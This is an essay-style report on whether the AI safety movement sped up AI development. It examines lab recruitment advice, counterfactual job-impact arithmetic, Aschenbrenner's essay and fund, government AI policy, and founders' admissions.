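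In July 2024, Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to drop its remaining OpenAI listings (*80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*). He accepted that a few people might do good at OpenAI, but thought this took unusual skill and judgement, and that a job board would attract people who had neither. The board's manager answered that a listing was not an endorsement, and that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models. He kept the listings and strengthened the warnings beside them.

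One commenter asked who would benefit from seeing the safety jobs on the board, since anyone qualified to do them would already know that OpenAI was hiring. This is a good objection to the board's usefulness, but it also implies that the board could have done only limited harm, because a listing that changes nobody's plans does not speed up AI. The board would matter mainly to undecided readers who took a listing as a sign of approval.

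80,000 Hours rewrote its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) in August 2024, and the guide's overall verdict is "it's complicated". An earlier version said that "many roles" could reduce risk, but the guide now says "some". It no longer lists the chance to shape a lab's approach as an advantage, and it says that wanting to influence a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. The disadvantages now include speeding up dangerous systems and losing one's objectivity to money and social pressure.

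In September 2026, 80,000 Hours still advised readers to avoid most jobs at frontier labs, including sales, fundraising and personnel as well as research that makes models stronger, unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about it as a force for good. This is a large exception, because the people most likely to apply to a lab already feel that way. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, and that his wife, Anthropic's president, owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

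### A "fossil fuel community"

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's policy of openness in 2015, compared AI safety to an imagined "fossil fuel community" that included both oil companies and environmentalists. Exxon and Shell would work on fossil fuel capabilities and Greenpeace on fossil fuel safety. They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Alexander wrote that two of the biggest AI safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI.

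Yet Alexander saw little to gain from ending the safety movement's friendship with the labs. The labs funded safety research and gave safety researchers access to their latest models. The movement also needed to recruit ordinary AI researchers, who might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. And a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the companies that respond to shame, letting less careful ones take the lead. He asked whether people would rather have OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook reach it in 2044, using hypothetical dates.

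His question assumes that OpenAI would still be the more careful company when it got there. Two years later, some people who had joined OpenAI to make it careful resigned because they no longer believed this.

The comparison also makes the AI labs look too good in one respect, because preventing oil spills for Exxon doesn't teach an environmentalist to find oil, whereas a safety researcher at a lab trains models with the same tools as the colleagues who make them more capable. In the comments under *What just happened?*, Sam Marks of Anthropic suggested a closer comparison, to an engineer who improves weapons targeting to spare civilians, knowing that the army will also fight better.

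### What a safety-minded employee can do

Safety researchers inside a lab can study stronger models, with more computing power, than almost anyone outside. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the most useful anywhere for suitable people. If nobody from the movement took these jobs, the labs would still build the models, but with weaker teams checking them. The case for working at a lab is strongest in information security, because preventing the theft of a powerful model helps however responsible its owner is.

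There is some testimony that insiders can change a company. A person who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. Colleagues lobbied for months before the safety team could publish more. It helped that respected safety researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, had joined, but also that the subject was becoming respectable outside DeepMind. They won more freedom to talk about risk, which is a much smaller concession for a company than delaying a model.

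A lab job also teaches people how frontier AI works and gives them a credential. 80,000 Hours says that early in a career, these benefits can matter more than the work itself. But people need time to learn skills at a lab and then use them elsewhere, and they may not have much time. In a May 2026 interview summarised by Qureshi (2026), 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd argued that AI could automate AI research within a few years.

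Some people who join frontier labs are openly unsure about the decision. Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, wrote that working there "might be the best way" for him to help. He was not confident of this, but thought it plausible enough to join and find out.

Employees can also warn the public if they see something dangerous. Several people already at the labs say privately that they would. But new recruits would find this hard, because labs are likely to share their most sensitive information only with senior staff. A whistleblower also gets only one chance, and needs evidence clear enough for outsiders to act on.

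### What the lab gets in return

80,000 Hours itself says that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up progress towards very powerful AI. Irving later left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute, explaining that safety work in a lab both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

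80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles try out for a different role instead. In the discussion of Raemon's post, people disagreed about whether OpenAI's safety jobs were really about safety. One critic was 55% confident that a job OpenAI labelled "safety" had much to do with preventing catastrophe, and only 25% confident that it did more good than harm. A defender pointed to OpenAI's published research on supervising and understanding models, and said he would be shocked if the company pushed people hired for such work into making models more capable. Someone else had heard of staff under heavy pressure to make their safety research useful for products. All of them were relying on impressions and private conversations.

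A respected safety team also makes a lab look more responsible, which helps it recruit people who will never work on safety. One commenter complained that 80,000 Hours had helped OpenAI in this way merely by interviewing the head of its safety team on a podcast.

The work can also change what people believe. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, thinks few people knowingly accept money to make a catastrophe more likely. In his view, their beliefs shift until a well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, and clever people just produce better justifications. Ngo gave an example from his own past. While writing his history of the field, he reread an old post about whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase the danger from AI, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he had been afraid that the movement would alienate OpenAI, where he later worked.

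High pay makes it harder for lab employees to act on any doubts they still have. They often earn more of their shares the longer they stay, and 80,000 Hours advises them to keep savings and friends outside the company so that they are able to leave.

### If somebody else would take the job

People who take these jobs often say that the lab would otherwise have hired somebody else. Suppose a new engineer does 100 units of work a year and the runner-up would have done 90. By hiring the engineer instead of the runner-up, the lab gains 10 units. If the work is harmful, the engineer has added only a tenth of the harm it does.

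The same calculation applies to useful jobs. A safety researcher who displaces someone 10% less productive adds only 10% of their own output to safety research, or more if the runner-up would have cared less about safety. It is therefore inconsistent to claim credit for all the good done in a job while accepting blame for only a tenth of the harm. A commenter on Ngo's post called this "a kind of accounting fraud".

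The calculation also leaves out the work the runner-up does elsewhere. If he goes to a second lab and displaces somebody who would have done 81 units there, that lab gains 9, and the industry has gained 19. If the chain continues through five labs, with each person 10% less productive than the one before, the industry gains 41. The speed of AI development depends on this total rather than on the original lab's gain, which is still only 10.

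Nor does a growing company have a fixed number of jobs. 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at AI labs as signs that they are short of talent. If there is a 30% chance that the lab would otherwise have left the post empty, its expected gain rises from 10 units to

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37.

80,000 Hours also raises the moral objection that someone who believes a job is harmful has good reason not to do it, even if another person will.

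The excuse that someone else would have taken the job is weakest for the first employees of a small lab. In 2019 very few people knew how to train a large language model, and the runner-up might have worked half as fast or preferred a different project. The excuse also gets weaker when many people rely on it, as it does for donors, because a lab that loses fifty recruits has to go fifty places further down its list of candidates.

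An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours compared one extra researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors at a major AI conference in 2021. If all of them contributed equally, one more would bring a year's progress forward by about an hour and a half. That may be a fair estimate for a typical recruit today, but it is useless for people like Irving or Dario Amodei, whose decisions changed what whole labs worked on. The adviser acknowledged that it did not apply to important labs or funders.

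### Advice from people who have worked at the labs

Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that speeding up a favoured AI developer is "very unlikely" to be the best option for anyone trying to improve the world. He would rather they joined independent organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, the American and British government institutes that test AI, or a developer's safety team. He thought it plausible that some people already on those teams should leave for the independent organisations.

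He also thinks that filling a lab with worried employees is a weak way to restrain it. He expects their influence to shrink quickly as AI does more of the research. He wrote that Anthropic already has many such people outside its safety teams, so one more adds little. He also wrote that its leaders have generally responded to good arguments without pressure from staff, but conceded that if they had fooled him, they would probably fool the next recruit too.

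This advice is more believable because it goes against his employer's interest in hiring. It also weakens a common justification for taking an ordinary job at Anthropic. But it doesn't rule out his own kind of work, and he warned readers that lab employees may exaggerate how much good a job at a lab would do.

The best example on the other side is Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this put his shares at risk, and became one of its best-known critics. Ngo named him as one of the few clear examples of integrity in the field.

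Kulveit replied that this example works against Ngo's advice to stay out of such companies, because a wiser Kokotajlo would never have joined OpenAI, and hardly anyone would then have listened to him. Kulveit's group had stayed out. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed how language models would improve if they had somewhere to write out their reasoning, but they published nothing, to avoid helping the labs. They got no credit for this, and the group struggled to raise money and keep people for the next few years.

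Another commenter was glad on balance that Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but would still tell the average MATS participant considering a governance job there "oh god definitely no". A third compared people like Kokotajlo to someone who joins an evil empire and leaks its invasion plans, and said that this does happen but that far more recruits simply help the empire.

Ngo thought he and Kokotajlo had been useful mainly because OpenAI forced them to learn how to deal with people who might mislead them. Neither had planned this, and Ngo believed that most of the safety researchers there had become worse at dealing with such people. He also admitted that he deserved little credit for leaving, since his main reason was that OpenAI had dissolved the team he worked with. Kokotajlo's career shows that joining a lab can do good, but few of his colleagues did what he did, which is why he is famous.

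## Warnings heard by investors and governments

The movement's warnings reached some investors and a few government leaders. Saying that AI could kill everyone implies that it could be enormously powerful, and a listener may act on that implication alone. Or a listener may believe both claims and decide to get the technology before someone worse does.

### Landau-Taylor's argument

Landau-Taylor thinks the movement is repeating a mistake. In the 2010s it persuaded software entrepreneurs that AI was the key to the future, and they founded labs. Now it is trying to persuade governments of the same thing. He writes that for a hundred years, whenever the American government became convinced that a new technology mattered, it pushed research forward for military purposes. He concludes that laws meant to slow AI companies would only move the work to the state, probably to the military and probably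 with the same researchers. He expects rationalists from Berkeley to take jobs in military labs and talk about safety there, as they did at the companies.

Landau-Taylor says he saw the first mistake coming. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why they thought an awareness campaign would help, given that it might inspire people to speed up the research. Both already knew the objection and called that outcome entirely plausible. As he recalls, neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this risk or seemed especially interested in the question. This account rests on his memory of private conversations twelve years earlier, and it shows only that some leaders knew of the risk. He admits that he wrongly imagined safety researchers sprinting to beat foreign projects, as in the Space Race, when the actual race was between American companies seeking profit.

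He also denies that delay would help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a government with five or ten more years to prepare might handle AGI less well. If he thought AGI was near, he would want it even sooner, but he sees no good reason to think it is. He criticizes the movement for failing by its own standards, whether or not its fears are justified.

Landau-Taylor's claim about the last hundred years is too strong. Nixon gave up germ weapons, and the United States let its nuclear power industry stagnate for decades. Landau-Taylor compares the AI safety movement to the environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to more coal-burning plants, but those environmentalists did help slow the technology they feared. His account of the entrepreneurs is better supported, since Musk and Altman both read Bostrom and publicly worried about AI before they started OpenAI.

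### Doom as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes his description of critics who "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes". These critics accept the promoters' claims of extraordinary change but describe risks instead of benefits. Vinsel criticized academics as well as journalists, because universities had been winning grants since the 1990s to study the social effects of one "emerging technology" after another.

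The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar charge against AI safety in their book *The AI Con* (2025). In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that "doomers" and "boosters" both believe AI is imminent and inevitable, and differ only over whether it will kill us or solve all our problems. Their book opens in late 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked guests at a forum for their "P(doom)", the probability that AI wipes out humanity. Hanna thinks this was the wrong question to ask while people were already using AI to make fake pornography and choose targets in war. Eye magazine also quotes Bender and Hanna's objection that people worried about humanity's future should be working to cut carbon emissions, but there is instead a rush towards ever larger models that use more energy.

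Landau-Taylor blames the movement for real breakthroughs. Bender and Hanna think the products don't do what their makers claim, so in their view the warnings mainly help to sell bad products. If they are wrong about the products, the money could still speed up AI development.

Some of their evidence is weak. To show that doomers and boosters are often the same people, Hanna cited "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity, and told KQED that its lead author works at OpenAI. But the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI a year before he published it. The heads of the labs would have been a better example, because they do warn about AI while selling it.

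Customers don't seem to need warnings about AI to want it. Bender told KQED that when she wrote about language models in 2020, she worried that readers would mistake their output for human writing. She was surprised that people were happy to read it knowing that a machine wrote it. ChatGPT's users wanted help with essays and code, and presumably few signed up because they feared extinction. Investors are more likely to respond to warnings of catastrophe, since they pay for what a company might become. They bought Anthropic's shares despite the long list of dangers in its prospectus, but this shows only that the warnings didn't deter them, not that the warnings attracted them.

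### Aschenbrenner's essay and his fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who started an investment fund based on an argument about AGI, came from inside the AI safety movement. He co-founded an effective altruism group at Columbia University, worked for FTX's charitable fund, and in 2023 joined the OpenAI team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking information. He says the real reason was a memo he had written calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient".

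Two months later he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. Extrapolating from the trend in AI's abilities, he argued that AGI could arrive as early as 2027. Aschenbrenner (2024) warned that failing to control superintelligence "could easily be catastrophic", and that a country that had it would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Safety researchers use the title phrase for a model's awareness of its own circumstances. According to Fortune (2025), he used it instead to refer to the need for governments and investors to recognise how soon AGI might come.

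He started a hedge fund with the same name. The founders of the payments company Stripe and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross backed it, and Carl Shulman, a researcher with long-standing ties to AI safety, became its director of research. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the initial sum at about $225 million, while Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the 'Nostradamus of AI'*, citing The New York Times, puts it at $100 million.

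The essay helped to bring in money. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor who put in some of his own, told Fortune that he had found the essay "provocative". Duncan also described how AI shares fell in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheaply built model. A large technology fund reportedly kept its shares because an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." IBTimes UK's *Who Is Leopold Aschenbrenner?* reports that some investors copied his trades.

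Within two years the fund was managing more than $20 billion. Stanciuc mentions one estimate that it returned 439%. If that covers the fund's whole life, it would have turned $225 million into about $1.2 billion, so most of the $20 billion must have come from later investors or lenders, who could judge the fund by its results as well as by an essay. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* reports a gain of 270% in the first five months of 2026. In July AI shares fell sharply. The fund, which had reportedly borrowed heavily to increase its bets, lost about two-thirds of its value and sold nearly all its listed shares to a rival, Citadel.

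Much of this money never reached a company that was building anything. When a fund buys listed shares, it usually pays another investor, and the company gains only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. Private investments can fund a company directly, and Aschenbrenner has made several, including in Anthropic and a chip start-up called MatX. After the crash he bet another $400 million, which Ngo says in *What just happened?* was meant to break a bottleneck in chip production. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported in November 2026 that the fund managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private holdings, and estimated that its Anthropic stake was worth $5 billion, though the fund may have paid far less for it.

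This is a doubtful example of a warning that backfired, because Aschenbrenner's investors understood him correctly. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if markets recognised AGI at once, "you could maybe make 100x". Many safety researchers thought he had turned their case for caution into a sales pitch, and a former strategist in effective altruism complained to Fortune that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital". The movement gave Aschenbrenner his contacts and much of his expertise, but it was his decision to present AGI as an investment opportunity.

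### The pull of working products

People in the movement had been warning about AGI for more than twenty years before investment reached its present scale. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI after seeing a model at work, and investment surged after ChatGPT, as sales grew rapidly. Ngo cites a report that five technology companies now spend more on capital investment than the whole world spends on producing oil and natural gas. These companies already had customers for computing power and had been building data centres for years.

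Fear of AI mattered far more before AI companies had products to sell. It led Tallinn to invest in DeepMind and Anthropic, and Musk to fund OpenAI. Landau-Taylor is therefore largely right about several founders and early backers, but revenue and working products are enough to explain most of what came later.

### The extinction statement and Bletchley

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. The three had met Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, six days earlier, and in June he announced a summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries including the United States and China agreed on a declaration that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic,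 harm".

Safety arguments clearly contributed to Sunak's decision to hold a summit and set up a safety institute, though he also wanted to attract AI companies to Britain. At the summit, Britain also raised its budget for AI supercomputers from £100 million to £300 million, partly so that researchers could test advanced models. It had already promised about £900 million for computing that March, two months before the extinction statement.

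Later summits focused more on investment. In Paris in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private spending on AI in France. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the same meeting that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Governments were now using a series of meetings that began with warnings about AI to promote it. Still, France would very likely have courted data-centre owners without the summits.

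### Calls for a Manhattan Project

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's essay, predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. One of his reasons was safety, since competing start-ups might race through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project with a clear lead could pause if its tests gave worrying results. He called his main claim descriptive, meaning that this would happen whether people liked it or not. He expected officials to change their minds less because of essays than because of events, such as enormous revenues, AI that could do office jobs, a frightening demonstration, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs.

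The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Fortune that he could imagine a general reading the essay and deciding that it "requires action". He worried that people who wanted to speed up AI at all costs would use it, even if Aschenbrenner did not share that aim. But Kannegieter (2024) argued on the legal site Lawfare that the essay's claims that AGI was imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

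In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner may have influenced the wording, but the commission's reason was rivalry with China, which Congress had created it in 2000 to study. Its recommendation did not mention the danger of losing control of AI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who promoted the idea, also advised the defence software company Palantir. Two years later, private companies still ran America's AGI research.

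President Trump announced Stargate, the data-centre project led by OpenAI, at the White House in January 2025. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* calls it a step towards the project Aschenbrenner wanted. The article notes that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of GDP at their peaks, which today would be about $100 billion, roughly Stargate's planned annual spending. But Stargate is privately funded, and journalists had reported in March 2024, before Aschenbrenner's essay, that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer under the same name.

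The Genesis Mission is closer to what Landau-Taylor predicted. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research using the government's data and supercomputers. His order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition", but it did not create a government lab to build AGI, and the mission would need funding from Congress.

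Trump's officials gave competition with China and faster science as their reasons, and David Sacks, his chief adviser on AI, mocked "doomer narratives". Landau-Taylor could answer that officials only had to absorb the claim about AI's power, and may have done so without knowing its source. Nobody can rule this out, but the comparison between countries counts against it. Britain took the warnings more seriously than most governments in 2023 but spent modestly. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where the movement has had little presence, are hosting some of the largest planned data centres.

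### Chip export controls

The movement's influence is easier to trace in American limits on chip exports. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had given $55 million to start a research centre at Georgetown University that studied China's dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment. The centre's founder, Jason Matheny, had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and later advised the Biden White House on technology and national security.

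But officials justified the controls by pointing to China's military, and the first Trump administration had already cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips. Rivalry with China was enough to produce some kind of control, though people from the movement probably helped choose the target.

These controls also differ from the other government measures because they can slow AI down. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips, not money. But the controls also gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips. In May 2024 it set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), although it had started similar funds in 2014 and 2019. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue, which suggests that fear of Chinese AGI was not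 his government's main motive.

China's ambition to lead the world in AI also predates the controls. In July 2017, two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, China published a plan to lead by 2030. The match made a bigger impression than any warning, so if the movement influenced that plan, it did so by helping DeepMind get started.

### "AI 2027" and the vice-president

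In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research while the United States and China race each other. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the United States slows down in time to regain control.

Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause, Vance wondered what would happen if China did not, and whether Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. His answer was an argument for racing, even though the scenario had warned in detail about a race. The scenario did not change his mind, but it can't have caused his position either, because he had given his speech against "hand-wringing" two months before it came out.

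### Whether the prediction has come true

American policy had changed little by autumn 2026. The Associated Press reported in late September that Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI. He also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for AI incidents. In October, according to Gizmodo, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

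Landau-Taylor has so far been right that the US government would not stop AI development through regulation, but only partly right that it would fund and organise the research itself. The Genesis Mission fits the second prediction, as do the contracts of up to $200 million each that the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. But those contracts were worth at most $800 million in total, less than 1% of what Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public.

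His case is weakest on causation. The American and Chinese governments have done the most to promote AI, and both had commercial and military reasons that would have been enough without the movement. The American government even rejected the movement's warnings while promoting AI. He made the prediction less than two years ago, and the state may yet take over the labs, perhaps after a serious accident. He would then be right about the outcome, but it would be very hard to tell how much the movement's warnings had contributed beyond the effect of the accident itself.

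## Public admissions and estimates of the speed-up

Several people who helped found, fund or staff the AI labs have since said that worry about AI sped up its development, or might have. Few of them estimated by how much. Most published estimates come from comment threads, and those for the larger effects range from a week to three years.

### Altman's praise for Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's newsletter item *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post.

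Altman's post was at least partly a tease. Yudkowsky had been warning for two decades that such systems would probably kill everyone, so he would hardly have welcomed the compliment. Smoking Robot took the post as Altman hitting back at a critic. But the two men were not open enemies. Later that month, Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes (TIME, 2023).

DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, reports that Altman suggested Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Altman may have been partly serious, since around that time he was arguing that finding the right algorithms early would make the arrival of AGI slower and safer. On that view, anyone who sped up the work had helped the world.

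Parts of Altman's tease are accurate. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, although Demis Hassabis had already spent a year planning how to reach Thiel. The profile's author says he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who admit, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. Altman had first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's founding, but the founders' emails from 2015 are mostly about Google, and the book that had worried Altman and Elon Musk was Bostrom's.

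Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" is much harder to believe. It would put Yudkowsky ahead of Geoffrey Hinton, Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Altman himself, and Altman offered nothing to support it.

### Yudkowsky on OpenAI and on himself

Yudkowsky's own remarks about OpenAI are accusations. By 2021 he had written, in an online argument about how much respect billionaires deserve, that its launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that nothing else the people involved had done in their lives mattered by comparison. Big Think quotes him as telling the podcaster Ezra Klein about the launch: "That was the day I realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this."

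Yudkowsky's reason seems to have been the one Scott Alexander gave at the time. Quotewise, a quotation site, attributes to him a remark that a conference about the risk of AI disaster produced OpenAI, and that its founders worried about secret elites getting AI when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it. The site is a poor source for exact wording, but the remark agrees with other accounts of the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico.

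Taken literally, his judgement also applies to people who had nothing to do with the launch, as a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out in 2021. If the launch was harmful enough to outweigh everything else its participants ever did, then even a small share in making AI risk popular could outweigh all the good the safety movement has done, and Yudkowsky has one of the largest shares.

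It is unclear whether Yudkowsky accepts that he helped speed up AI development. One LessWrong reader claimed that "by his own admission" he had mainly got people interested in AI, helped DeepMind and OpenAI come into existence, and made things dramatically worse by his own standards. Another only vaguely remembered him saying things like that, and thought he would be wrong if he had. The second reader had expected AGI to come from finance or from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and considered OpenAI and DeepMind a clear improvement for which Yudkowsky deserved credit.

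That exchange is too weak to count as an admission. The statements Yudkowsky certainly made are about failure. In April 2022, according to TIME, he announced that his institute's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chances of survival at 0%. He could believe that his efforts to prevent a disaster failed without believing that they brought it closer.

### What Tallinn and Irving conceded

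Jaan Tallinn told Semafor in April 2023 that "Plan A failed," after he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups in the hope of steering AI towards safety. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded would not sign the open letter asking for a six-month pause, and he saw a mismatch between their private concern and their reluctance to act publicly. Anthropic answered that its policy was not to sign petitions.

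Tallinn came closer to admitting acceleration when he described leading Anthropic's first funding round. He said it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation". Semafor explains that he meant one more competitor, which could speed up development. He tried to limit the danger by pressing for someone he trusted, the safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser, to join the company's board. He did not say how much he thought the investment had sped up development. Two years later he still rated Anthropic far above other labs for safety, but doubted that anyone should be doing what it did.

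Geoffrey Irving's admission is the most direct, since it concerns his own work. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that technical safety work in labs "speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI" as well as improving safety. But the remark was a small part of a recruiting post for the British institute he had joined in April 2024. He moved mainly because safety research was progressing too slowly and too few senior researchers were working on policy. He still thought safety work in labs was often justified, and he did not name GPT-2, Gopher or any other project.

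Irving has since urged many safety researchers to leave the labs for governments and non-profits. His main argument in a 2026 interview was that the labs already had many safety researchers, so an additional one achieved less there than elsewhere. His reason was not that their work made AI arrive sooner.

In July 2026, Musk conceded that founding OpenAI ended up speeding the race, the plainest such admission by any founder. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo admits that he joined OpenAI largely for prestige and closeness to power. He calls the movement's influence on AI capabilities "not a subtle effect" but declines to say with confidence that it was bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to reason reliably about consequences on that scale. He complains that almost none of the movement's most influential figures, a group in which he includes Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and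 Carl Shulman, have published an account of what they got right and wrong.

People inside the labs had reasons not to speak publicly. In 2021 a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind wrote that people with inside experience and a bad impression of OpenAI felt constrained and conflicted about speaking out. He included himself, since he now worked for a competitor. The lack of many public admissions is therefore weak evidence that there was little to disclose.

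### Accusations without a number

By 2021 Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had given OpenAI $30 million. That year Alexander Berger, then its co-chief executive, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the writer Michael Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to accelerate AI. Berger said he had not seen the community grapple with this possibility much, but he did not say that Nielsen was right or that the acceleration was clearly bad.

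Five years later, the charge had become more specific. In the 2026 essay *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj, who came to effective altruism around 2013, blames a small group of effective altruists for RLHF and the scaling laws. The essay compares them with virologists who make dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and argues that without the scaling laws nobody would have been willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model.

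That claim is too strong, because Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI before the scaling laws paper appeared, and Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were all training larger language models by early 2020. The essay acknowledges that "the counterfactual is unknown" and that all this might have happened anyway. Oliver Habryka's 2023 statement about a "quite large" effect on timelines also doesn't establish what would have happened otherwise.

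### Six months to three years

The largest published figure comes from a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. A commenter whom another participant called Ryan guessed that people motivated by effective altruism or longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, had sped up timelines by "6 months to 3 years" through their work at OpenAI. He said this was higher than the estimates of other people he talked to.

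Ryan defended the OpenAI grant as probably the best Open Philanthropy had made. He thought the board seat was a cheap way to gain useful influence. A critic replied that the grant could still have done net harm, even if it had made the race only 0.001% faster. Ryan answered that he would gladly accept a speed-up of that size for an OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, though he thought the true figure was far higher. The critic said that a 0.1% speed-up might be enough to outweigh that benefit, but was too uncertain to insist.

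Those percentages differ more than they seem to. If AGI would otherwise have been ten years away, 0.001% of that time is 53 minutes and 0.1% is less than four days. Ryan's own range, six months to three years, would be 5% to 30%.

He reasoned that $30 million was tiny compared with the value of the work people from the movement had done at OpenAI, so the people mattered much more than the money. He later added that the grant was not the reason most of them worked there. He did not show how he arrived at his range of six months to three years, or say what event "timelines" ran to, though in such discussions it is usually AGI. He also left out DeepMind's first funding and everything Anthropic did after its founders left OpenAI.

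The range is plausible for GPT-3, which might well have come a year or two later without OpenAI's safety researchers. The same figure applies to AGI only if the whole delay would have lasted until then.

The critic thought that if Ryan was even close to right, the grant looked worse than before. Ryan believed in a larger speed-up than most people did, but still thought that having these people at OpenAI had probably been good on balance because of their safety work and influence.

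The published numbers are guesses by informed people, most of whom were defending or attacking a decision at the time. None comes from a formal study, and no formal study of the movement's total effect appears to exist. Yudkowsky once predicted precisely when superhuman AI would arrive, but he has stopped giving dates and says "Stop making up these numbers" in a profile that DT Next reprinted.

### What would have driven AI anyway

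The AI safety movement did not contribute to the result that made deep learning famous. In 2012 Hinton and his two students won an image-recognition contest with a program whose five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained the program on two consumer graphics cards in about a week.

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind GPT and nearly every large language model since. They were trying to improve machine translation. Their best model took only three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips. Because they published the design, anyone could copy it, and OpenAI built the first GPT on it the following year.

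The computing power used to train the leading models has also grown, and the research group Epoch AI estimates the rate at four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That growth began long before safety researchers had much to do with language models. A participant in the discussion of the OpenAI grant used a figure of 4.2 times a year, which compounds to about 1,300-fold in five years.

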